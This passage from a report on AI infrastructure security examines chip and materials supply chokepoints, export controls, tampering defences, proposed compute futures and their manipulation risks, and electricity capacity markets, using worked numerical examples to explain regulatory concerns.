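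HMN offered to build SeaMeWe-6, a cable from Singapore to France, for about $500 million, roughly a third less than SubCom's first offer, according to a 2023 Reuters investigation. American officials suspect that Chinese subsidies make such bids possible, though a low price doesn't prove a subsidy. The American government also offered training grants to telecoms companies along the route and warned them that HMN might face sanctions. SubCom won the contract in 2022 for about $600 million. Both governments were using economic power to decide who would control the cable. This fits the wider policy sense of market manipulation, though neither government created a false price in the legal sense.

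The United States also uses licences, which any company landing an international cable there must get from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Under rules it adopted in August 2025, the FCC by default refuses applicants controlled by a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia. The rules also restrict equipment from suppliers the FCC considers a security risk and require licence holders to have physical and cyber security plans.

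The European Union has relied more on advice and money. In February 2026, the European Commission published a "toolbox" of measures for member states, such as reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers, and set aside €347 million for cable projects. The toolbox is not binding, so each government decides how strictly to apply it.

Neither approach covers the whole network. HMN built the PEACE cable, which runs from Pakistan to France with a branch to Kenya. American licence rules do not apply to a cable that does not land in the United States, even if an American AI company's customers depend on it.

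## Chips, equipment and materials as points of attack

An AI server contains parts and materials from many countries, and its production passes through several chokepoints. A rival state can exploit this by tampering with parts, stopping a factory or shipment, or withholding exports. It can also gain control of a supplier's market by underpricing competitors or buying stakes in them. All of these have happened in the electronics industry since 2023, but none has stopped companies from building AI data centres. The war with Iran cut off about 30% of the world's helium without interrupting chipmaking. China's limits on mineral exports did more damage, mostly to carmakers, and helped China bargain with the United States. The United States uses the same chokepoints to restrict chip exports to China.

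### From raw material to rack

An AI processor starts as a disc of very pure silicon called a wafer. Machines build circuits on the wafer in layers, using light to print the pattern for each layer, a step called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, as Tom's Hardware notes. ASML relies on two German firms, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, and can raise its output only gradually, according to heise online's *Memory manufacturers account for most of ASML's revenue*.

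TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market reached 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 71% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC 5%. These figures include simpler chips for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's share of AI processor manufacturing.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts South Korea's SK hynix at 50% of HBM sales in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American company Micron at 18%. SK hynix had 64% a year earlier, so the HBM market has become less concentrated. Memory is also the largest expense among AI chip components. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025,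 while the processor's share stayed at 13% to 14%.

Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries dense, short wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, and a shortage of CoWoS capacity held back AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, as Epoch AI explains. TSMC has since raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC.

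A loss of packaging or memory would probably hurt AI companies more than an equal loss of processor capacity. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. If TSMC lost some processor lines, it could in principle give AI customers the capacity that now makes phone chips. Packaging and HBM suppliers have few other customers whose share they could redirect to AI companies.

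Assembly firms, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the packaged chips on boards with power converters, network parts and cooling plates. These parts have more suppliers, but some depend on scarce materials. Power converters and the lasers in optical links can contain gallium. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, go into magnets for fans, hard drives and the motors of chipmaking machines. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and find leaks.

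| Stage or material | Main source | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | 75% (third quarter of 2026) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Newly refined gallium | China | 99% (2024) |
| Rare-earth refining | China | 90% |
| Helium | Qatar | 30% (before the war) |

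### Altered and counterfeit parts

In May 2024 an American court sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. His suppliers in China and Hong Kong had modified old or cheap devices to look like new and expensive ones. Hospitals, schools and the American military bought the counterfeit devices, and some failed. Aksoy did it for money and no state was involved, but the case shows that counterfeit equipment can get past buyers who have good reason to be careful.

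In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Israel had tampered with exploded in Lebanon. Israel had arranged for the armed group Hezbollah to buy them from what looked like an ordinary supplier. The explosions killed and injured civilians as well as Hezbollah members. Pagers are far simpler than AI servers, but Hezbollah did not discover the tampering in time even though it was on guard against Israeli intelligence.

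There is no well-documented case of a state sabotaging AI chips before delivery. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors", hidden means of access, in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that they existed, and the regulators published no evidence. The following month Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Installing a tracker requires the same access to goods in transit that a saboteur would need.

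#### Checking parts from the factory to the rack

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a buyer would have to do to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Its first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and much of it concerns the supply chain.

The buyer first records where each part came from and who handled it (its provenance). It also lists its suppliers, what they provide and how critical each product is. Main contractors must pass their security terms on to subcontractors, and the checks extend to fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers. For some parts, the buyer accepts only manufacturers and sellers it has already approved. These measures make fraud harder, but a counterfeiter can also forge the paperwork.

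Buyers therefore inspect the parts themselves, for example with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. A large site has too many chips to examine every one closely, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for tests on a sample of AI chips before the buyer accepts them. The chance of catching tampering depends on how many chips the attacker altered. If a fraction *p* of the chips is altered and the buyer tests *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

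- With 1% altered, testing 300 chips gives a 95% chance.
- With 0.01% altered, or ten chips in 100,000, testing 300 gives a 3% chance.

Even those figures assume that the test always detects an altered chip. Sampling therefore works well against a bad batch but poorly against a few carefully chosen chips.

Signing a chip's firmware, the basic software that runs it, protects against some changes that inspectors cannot see. The maker uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for each approved version, and the chip checks the signature before running the code. If someone has changed the code, the signature no longer matches and the chip should refuse to run it. The chip can also send the operator a signed report of what it is running (attestation). Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to confirm before acceptance that the chips reject unsigned code and produce valid reports.

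A signature only proves that the holder of the key approved the code. The SolarWinds hackers got their malicious update signed as genuine. Signatures also don't protect against someone who alters the chip's circuits during manufacture, because a backdoor there could bypass every later check. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask chip companies to guard against tampering from design onwards.

Today's products fall short of the draft. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor in the server, and commercial chipmakers do not design their chips to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so buyers have to request them long before ordering chips.

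Using several suppliers limits the damage if one is compromised. The draft requires two encryption devices from different makers on links between sites, so an attacker who had compromised one would still have to defeat the other. This is much harder with AI processors. A company could buy from both Nvidia and AMD, but TSMC makes the leading chips for both. Where there are no real alternative suppliers, the draft accepts other safeguards.

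The last defence is custody, which means knowing who has the equipment at every point from the factory to the rack. Sealed packaging, vetted carriers and guarded storage help, and some devices can erase their secret keys if they detect tampering. Smuggling cases show how easily custody can break down. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by replacing their labels with those of an invented company. The smugglers wanted working chips, so they had no reason to damage them, but later buyers could not have trusted the labels.

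### Disrupted factories and shipments

Helium is the best test so far of what happens when war interrupts the chip supply chain. It is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar's comes from Ras Laffan, the world's largest liquefied natural gas plant. QatarGas, the state energy company, halted production there on 2 March 2026 because of Iranian drone attacks, and two days later told customers it could not meet its contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, so helium already in containers could not leave the Gulf.

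Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that the shortage would affect chip factories within weeks. Asian factories looked exposed. South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026). Taiwan's dependence is less certain. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier, whereas Firstpost gives about 30% for helium. The higher figure covers rare gases as a group, which may explain part of the gap.

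The helium shortage did not stop chip factories. According to Petroni and Orru in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, TSMC said in June that it expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none. Counterpoint Research found that contract chipmakers' revenue grew by 13% in the third quarter, which would be hard to explain if they had been short of an essential gas.

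Helium stocks gave the chipmakers time. In April TSMC had more than two months' supply, and the South Korean government said it had secured about four months' worth for its chip industry. TSMC's leading factories also recover 80% to 90% of the helium they use. A factory that recovers 85% has to buy only 15 units for every 100 it uses, so a given stock lasts much longer. Further up the supply chain, the gas company Linde opened a storage cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than three billion cubic feet of helium, roughly a year of American production.

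Chipmakers could also outbid nearly all other helium users, according to a Moody's analyst quoted by Petroni and Orru. Helium accounts for less than 1% of the cost of making a wafer, so doubling its price raises that cost by less than 1%. Chipmakers use only about a quarter of the world's helium, so the remaining supply was enough for them, and other buyers presumably had to manage with less.

About 30% of the helium supply was still cut off on 6 November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), and other unreactive gases would cost far more. The United States has become the main source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). Wang warned in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) that relying on American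 helium carries its own concentration risk.

The chip industry's success in coping with disrupted helium supplies is weak evidence that it could cope with losing factories. Helium can be stored and bought from producers in several countries, but there is no substitute for TSMC. Iran was also attacking Qatar's gas industry in general, so the case does not show how well chipmakers would cope with an opponent who was trying to stop chip production.

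### Withheld exports

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Under the same order, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to any American buyer were "not to be permitted in principle" (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The order came a day after the United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and most observers took it as retaliation.

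China then restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and widened the rules in October. The October version required case-by-case approval for rare earths used to make advanced chips and covered some goods made outside China with Chinese materials. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules and its ban on gallium exports to the United States for a year.

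China now renews the suspensions for about two months at a time. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on its rare-earth measures to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended the pause on the gallium clause to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China had not dismantled its controls, since exporters still need licences and the ban on American military users remains, in comments carried by Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). American companies can therefore buy gallium for now, but they cannot be sure of being able to after 27 January.

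The gallium ban caused only limited shortages. Gallium became much more expensive outside China, but there is no sign that the ban stopped anyone from building AI servers. American imports of antimony, which the ban also covered, jumped from Thailand and Mexico afterwards, which suggests that traders were moving some Chinese metal to the United States through other countries. The rare-earth rules caused more disruption. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of rare-earth magnets.

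The controls worked better as a bargaining tool. In the 2025 truce, the United States suspended a new rule that would have applied its export controls to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklist. It has since extended that suspension too, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's controls were only one of several issues in the talks, so nobody can say how much they contributed to the US concession.

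States also withhold exports to protect their own supply. Russia restricted helium exports in April 2026 to keep enough at home, and China banned them temporarily on 10 July. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) took the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. Foreign buyers lose the gas whatever the motive, and *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (Euronews, 2026) described Europe as scrambling to secure its share. The motive still affects the remedy, because a government that is short of helium will not release it in exchange for a trade concession.

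#### Stockpiles

A stockpile is the simplest defence against an export ban, because it gives buyers time to find another source. The United States had no government stockpile of gallium when the Chinese ban began. It once held a large helium stockpile in Texas, but Congress ordered its sale in 2013, and the government completed it in 2024, less than two years before the Gulf supply failed. According to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026), the Energy Department named helium a critical material on 23 October 2026, which makes more federal finance available to producers.

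In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a mineral reserve that manufacturers could draw on in a shortage, funded by a $10 billion government loan and nearly $2 billion of private money. It is too new to judge, but buying minerals for a reserve while supplies are tight can push up prices.

Japan's experience is the most encouraging. After China interrupted rare-earth supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan built up stocks, developed products that needed less of the metals and helped finance the Australian mining company Lynas. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. That took more than a decade, and Japan still depends on China for some of the rarest metals.

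### Underpricing competitors

A low price is normally good for buyers. American competition law treats it as predatory only if a company sells below its costs and is likely to recover the losses by raising prices once its rivals have gone. A state that subsidises an industry for strategic reasons may never try to recover the money, because it gains from leaving foreign buyers with no other supplier. The legal test can therefore miss the harm that worries security officials.

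Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore. China greatly expanded its gallium production in the 2010s, the price fell, and plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it. By the time China introduced export licences in 2023, its foreign customers had few alternatives. Beijing may not have planned this, since producers can oversupply a market with a by-product without intending to, but the customers were just as dependent either way.

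The American company Wolfspeed is a more recent example. It makes wafers of silicon carbide, a material for power electronics, and it sought bankruptcy protection in June 2025 while Chinese makers were cutting their prices. Chinese competition was probably one of several causes, since Wolfspeed also had billions of dollars of debt from building new factories, and demand from electric-car makers was lower than it had expected. The company survived by persuading its lenders to cancel most of the debt.

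In December 2025 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was using unfair methods to dominate the market for older chips. Servers need these chips for power and control, although other chips train the AI models. The agency announced a tariff on the Chinese chips but set it at zero until June 2027, which gives Chinese producers another year and a half to gain customers.

Fast growth does not prove predatory pricing. The Chinese memory maker CXMT raised its share of the market for DRAM, the standard type of working memory, from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But the value of that market grew almost fivefold in that year, according to Counterpoint Research. When customers are paying far more than before for all the memory they can get, a newcomer can gain share without undercutting its rivals.

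#### Price floors

A government can protect a producer from underpricing by guaranteeing a minimum price. In July 2025 the US Defense Department promised MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50, or $50 million for every 1,000 tonnes. The department also agreed to invest $400 million in the company and to buy the magnets from a new factory.

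The guarantee stops rivals from bankrupting MP Materials just by lowering the price, and it helped the company raise money to expand. It has not yet ended American dependence on China, because the magnet factory is not due to open until 2028. It also exposes taxpayers, because the government owes more as Chinese rare earths get cheaper. Other mines get no such protection. In February 2026 Vice President Vance proposed a wider scheme, in which allied countries would trade minerals at agreed minimum prices.

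### Buying into a supplier

Investment screening lets a government block a foreign purchase of a domestic company or attach conditions to it. In the United States, a committee led by the Treasury reviews such deals. Many European countries introduced or strengthened screening laws in the past few years, after Chinese companies had bought some of their chipmakers.

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia's takeover of a factory in Newport, Wales, shows that governments can use screening to undo a deal, but that late screening is disruptive. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and Nexperia took over the chip factory two years later. The British government reviewed the takeover afterwards and ordered Nexperia to sell. The American company Vishay completed its purchase of the factory in March 2024. This gave the factory an owner the government wanted, but only after nearly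 three years of uncertainty for the workers.

In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared that the company's technology and production would move to China. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which finishes about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda stopped a plant in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China had begun to allow exports again.

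Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, and most go into cars. Its case is still a warning to buyers of AI servers, because a shortage of a part that costs a few cents can hold up a much more expensive product. It also shows that owning or controlling a company's head office does not guarantee supply from its factories abroad, since the Dutch authorities could remove Nexperia's chief executive but could not make its factory in China ship chips.

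### American chip export controls

The United States uses the same chokepoints against China. It began restricting exports of chipmaking equipment in 2019, restricted AI chips in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years, as Egan recounts. The rules cover many foreign products made with American technology, so they also bind TSMC. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China. In December 2024 the United States extended its restrictions to high-bandwidth memory.

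China's commerce ministry called the December 2024 rules economic coercion. Two years later, Chinese experts quoted by Ma urged Washington to stop using restrictions as a bargaining tool. China defends its own mineral controls on grounds that an American official might use to defend chip controls. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told Global Times that the mineral controls safeguard national security and help prevent wider instability (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

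American officials answer that their controls target a narrow set of chips with military value, whereas China has restricted basic materials that whole industries need. This argument has some merit, but it became harder to make in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. That payment would not reduce any danger the chip poses in Chinese hands. Neither country's controls are market manipulation in the legal sense, since both governments restrict supply openly.

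Controls have had a mixed effect on China. None of the three main HBM suppliers is Chinese, and SMIC's share of contract chipmaking has stayed at about 5% since the second quarter of 2025. But the market has grown so quickly that SMIC has had to set revenue records to keep that share. Counterpoint Research attributes the latest record to strong local demand and orders moving from overseas. Focus Taiwan, citing TrendForce data, reports that SMIC was only half a percentage point behind Samsung in the second quarter of 2026. Controls give Chinese customers a reason to buy Chinese chips, even inferior ones, and the revenue helps Chinese chipmakers improve.

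Egan supports the controls but warns about their drawbacks. Smugglers have brought restricted chips into China, and the Chinese state has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a national fund. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped exports of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the caps, but by then other governments had seen that Washington could limit their access to compute. Some close allies have since called for AI computing that does not depend on the United States, a reaction much like that of American officials to Chinese gallium.

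### What it costs to diversify

A second source of supply usually costs more than the first, or buyers would already be using it. AMD's chief executive said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's new factories in Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that processors account for about 14% of spending on AI chip components, so even a 20% increase in their price would raise that spending by less than 3%. The same increase in the price of memory, which accounts for 63%, would raise it by almost 13%.

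Time is the bigger obstacle to moving chip production. TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020, and volume production started there at the end of 2024. When Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a war over Taiwan would still have stopped them. A country that moves one stage of production remains dependent until it has moved the others, and companies racing to build data centres will not wait for that.

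Supply contracts can be quicker to sign than factories are to build. Samsung and SK hynix signed additional long-term helium agreements within weeks of the Qatari shutdown, and both reportedly accepted higher prices, according to TrendForce.

Diversifying suppliers can also make tampering easier. Each new supplier brings its own staff, subcontractors and delivery routes, and the buyer has to check them all. A company that rushes to add a second supplier, perhaps because an export ban has cut off the first, is likely to check it less carefully.

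## Manipulation of compute and electricity prices

AI companies rent much of their compute, and every data centre buys electricity. Someone who manipulates either price can take money from these companies without physically attacking a data centre. Exchanges want to launch futures on the rental price of AI chips, and the American regulator has been examining whether these futures would be too easy to manipulate. No case of compute price manipulation is publicly known. Companies have paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle cases of electricity price manipulation, but real demand explains much of the recent rise in electricity prices around data centres.

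### How companies sell compute

Cloud companies rent out AI chips on several kinds of terms:

- **On demand:** the customer pays a posted hourly rate and can stop at any time.
- **Spot:** the customer gets spare capacity at a discount, but the provider can take it back.
- **Reserved or committed:** the customer promises to pay for months or years in return for a lower rate.
- **Private contract:** a large customer negotiates the price, location and terms, often for a whole cluster.

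On-demand rates for compute are public, but the largest customers seldom pay them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, writes in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that private agreements appear to account for most of the market's value and that the parties tend not to disclose them.

Compute providers and AI developers both have reasons to keep prices secret. A provider that gives one customer a discount does not want the others to ask for it, and a developer does not want rivals to know its costs. No rule requires either of them to report the price. The chief executive of Silicon Data, a company that tracks chip rents, says that two buyers of identical capacity could pay "wildly different prices" without knowing who got the better deal.

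The CFTC cites an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the compute installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year.

### The planned futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. Most compute futures would be settled in cash, with no chips delivered. If a buyer agrees to $2.50 per chip-hour and the price at expiry is $3.00, the seller pays the buyer 50 cents for each chip-hour in the contract. If the price is $2.00, the buyer pays the seller 50 cents instead. The price at expiry comes from a published settlement index, so anyone who can move the index can change who pays and how much.

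In May 2026 CME Group, the largest American futures exchange company, announced that it would launch compute futures based on Silicon Data's indices of on-demand rents (CME Group 2026). Three months later it specified two contracts, one tracking the rent of Nvidia's H100 chip and the other that of the newer B200. Each would represent a month's rent, and CME planned to start trading on 5 October.

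That same May, its rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) announced futures with Ornn, another company that tracks chip prices (Kutler, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*, 2026). Other exchanges followed, including Nodal Exchange, which specializes in electricity futures (Markets Media, *Nodal Exchange, Compute Desk to Launch Compute Futures*, 2026).

| Exchange | Index provider | What the futures would track |
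|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | H100 and B200 rents |
| ICE | Ornn | Chip rents |
| ICE | NATIVX | Compute and connectivity, adjusted for energy use |
| Nodal Exchange | Compute Desk | Chip rents |

#### Where approval stands

The CFTC published its request for comment on 19 August. In it, the agency asks for evidence and does not propose any rules, as the lawyers Larsen, Littman and colleagues explain in *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026). The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, supports compute futures and has said that America needs them to win the AI race.

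On 21 September the CFTC told CME that its contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (金融界, 2026). CME therefore missed its October launch. On 23 October its chief executive, Terry Duffy, still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*).

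Neither the CFTC nor CME appears to have announced an approval, a refusal or a new launch date since the review period ended. Under CFTC rules, a contract submitted for approval normally counts as approved at the end of the period unless the agency objects or the exchange agrees to more time. CME may therefore have approval but not have launched the contract, or it may have agreed to extend the review.

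Duffy has also complained of unequal treatment. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that he questioned the long review of CME's contract when Kalshi, a prediction market company, already offered a similar product.

By late October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). Ornn wants the agency to apply existing law flexibly (Lai, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*, 2026). The Hyperliquid Policy Center, which lobbies for blockchain-based trading, proposed futures on chip rental prices and on the price of AI output (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). It also asked for standards on settlement indices, surveillance and risk controls (Srinivasan, *Hyperliquid urges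 CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*, 2026). Ornn would earn money from these markets, so its confidence in them is weak evidence that they would be hard to manipulate.

### What worries the regulator

American law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The test applies to the contract's design, so the CFTC can object before anyone has done anything wrong. For a cash-settled contract, the settlement price must be reliable, commercially acceptable, public and timely. It must also come from a market that has enough trading and is hard to manipulate, a requirement that the compute market might not meet.

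Some compute indices rely partly on posted rates, which providers set themselves. A provider that also held futures could profit by changing its posted rate, even if few customers paid it. The CFTC also asks what would stop a provider from steering capacity towards or away from a marketplace whose trades are used to calculate the index, or from timing its own trades to affect the index.

The best-known precedent is LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow. Traders at several banks got colleagues to adjust the estimates to benefit their trading positions, and in 2012 Barclays paid about $450 million to American and British authorities. The manipulation went on for years even though LIBOR was a long-established and very widely used benchmark.

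Using only real transactions would avoid that problem but leave the index with less data. On a day with few public trades, one unusual deal can shift the average. The CFTC has asked how many trades and separate contributors an index should require.

Supply is also concentrated in the five big American hyperscalers, although they use much of their compute themselves. Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, told a CFTC advisory committee that Silicon Data's indices do not depend on a few hyperscalers' prices. They draw on many "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and on a marketplace called Compute Exchange. That reasonably answers the worry about hyperscalers, but Wilson is not neutral. DRW and CME's investment arm both own stakes in Silicon Data, and Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange, which has the same chief executive as Silicon Data. Although these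 ties don't show that anyone has influenced the indices, they mean the CFTC should want independent checks on how Silicon Data calculates them.

Nobody can store compute either, because an unused chip-hour is lost. If oil futures become too expensive relative to oil, traders can buy oil, store it and sell it through the futures market, which brings the two prices back together. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) explains that this link doesn't hold for compute, so futures prices depend on the rents traders expect, plus a risk premium. Owners also have no stockpile to release if someone drives up the price. But electricity is hard to store too, and it has had a futures market for decades, so this problem alone should not rule out compute futures.

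Finally, an exchange can see the trades on its own market but not the private contracts behind the index. A trader could lose money on a private rental and make more on futures, and the exchange would see only the futures trades. The CFTC asks whether exchanges should have to share information with every provider and marketplace that contributes prices, and whether it should allow a contract at all if it cannot check the underlying data.

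### How a trader could profit from a thin index

Suppose the index is the average price of 10,000 chip-hours, all rented at $2.50 each. A trader holds futures on one million chip-hours, which pay out if the index rises. The trader then rents another 1,000 chip-hours at $3.50 each.

- The old index is $25,000 ÷ 10,000 = $2.50.
- The new index is ($25,000 + $3,500) ÷ 11,000 = $2.591, a rise of about 9.1 cents.
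- The trader has overpaid by 1,000 × $1 = $1,000.
- The futures gain 1,000,000 × 9.09 cents = about $90,900.

The trader makes almost $90,000 after subtracting the overpayment, and that money comes from whoever sold the futures. For an index built this way, the gain per dollar overpaid is the size of the futures position divided by the total volume in the index, which here is 1,000,000 ÷ 11,000, or about 91. The scheme loses money if the position is smaller than the volume in the index.

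A position limit, which caps how many contracts one trader may hold, reduces the first number. Wider data increases the second.

| Volume already in the index | Futures position | Futures gain | Result after $1,000 overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chip-hours | 1,000,000 | $90,909 | $89,909 profit |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | $9,091 | $8,091 profit |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $909 | $91 loss |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $990 | $10 loss |
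| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $999 | $1 loss |

A position limit tight enough to protect the smallest index would make the futures almost useless, because 10,000 chip-hours is only about 14 chips running for a month. Basing the index on more data is better protection because it lets honest firms hold larger positions, but it requires cooperation from the providers, who now keep most of that data private.

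Trade reporting makes the trader more likely to be caught if it lets the regulator match the overpriced rental to the same trader's futures. A $1 million penalty would cancel the expected profit in the first row if the chance of having to pay it were above about 9%. The law allows penalties of more than $1 million for each act of manipulation, or three times the gain if that is higher.

The example leaves out some obstacles to manipulation. An index provider might discard a price 40% above the rest, and other sellers would quickly offer chips at $3.50. It also leaves out posted rates, which a seller might be able to raise without anyone paying more.

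Even successful manipulation of this kind would only move money from one group of traders to another. It would not destroy any compute, so it is a poor way for a state to slow a rival's AI programme. The indirect harm could be larger. Lenders accept AI chips as collateral, and a false index could lead them to lend too much, or to refuse a loan that would have paid for a new data centre.

### How futures could help smaller firms

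Suppose a start-up will need 100,000 chip-hours in six months and buys futures for that amount at $2.60 per chip-hour. If rents rise to $3.50, it pays $350,000 to rent the chips but receives $90,000 from the futures. If rents fall to $2.00, it pays $200,000 in rent and loses $60,000 on the futures. Either way, its compute costs $260,000.

Hyperscalers can protect themselves by owning chips, and large developers by negotiating long contracts, but smaller firms have fewer options. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a better financial market for compute, partly to help start-ups and academics get access. Providers could also sell futures to protect themselves against falling rents. Wilson argues that this would make it cheaper to finance data centres. Even a firm that never traded could use the published price when bargaining with a provider.

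Compute futures protect a firm only to the extent that their index tracks the rent the firm pays. Chmiel describes a company that rents H200 chips in one region while its futures track H100 or B200 rents from many places. If H200 rents rise and the index does not, the company pays more and receives nothing. Futures traders must also post cash when the price moves against them, and a start-up may not have enough. Futures that pay out in cash also don't secure access to chips, so if an attack destroyed a large data centre, a firm might receive a payout but find no spare capacity to rent.

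Members of the CFTC's advisory committee disagreed about how to introduce compute futures. According to *From perpetuals to compute futures* (2026), an account by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, several questioned whether the compute rental market was mature enough. Some wanted exemptions that would let exchanges test new products first, whereas Wilson thought the existing approval process was enough. A small launch with low position limits seems safer, because traders with larger positions can gain more from manipulating an index. The CFTC could raise the limits as more rental data became public.

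### Manipulation and scarcity in electricity markets

Electricity prices can rise because of scarcity, market power, or manipulation, which are easy to confuse. Scarcity means that demand has grown faster than supply, and market power means that a seller is large enough to raise the price by itself. Either can lead to high prices without anyone breaking the law. Manipulation, under the rule that FERC enforces, requires that a trader knowingly or recklessly commit fraud or deceit.

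The difference matters most in PJM, the grid that serves Virginia's data centres. PJM holds capacity auctions to pay power stations to be available in a future year, and consumers cover the cost through their bills. The price for most of the region rose from about $29 per megawatt-day to $270 in the July 2024 auction. It reached the price cap of about $333 in December 2025.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse, estimated that demand from existing and forecast data centres added $23.1 billion to the cost of the three auctions up to December 2025, or 49% of the total. The company did not accuse the data centres of manipulation.

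#### Withholding

A power company can sometimes earn more by withholding some of its capacity from the market. Suppose it sells 1,000 megawatts of capacity at $300 per megawatt-day, earning $300,000 a day. If it holds back 100 megawatts and the price rises to $360, the other 900 earn $324,000. Withholding works best when supply is tight, so rapid data centre growth makes it more tempting. A price cap limits the temptation because withholding cannot push the price above the cap.

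Monitoring Analytics concluded that some owners had used market power in the July 2024 auction by withholding plants that PJM's rules exempted from the duty to take part, such as wind, solar and storage. Because the rules allowed this, PJM proposed ending the exemption for these plants, and FERC approved the change in 2025. Monitoring Analytics also blamed PJM's market design for part of the price rise.

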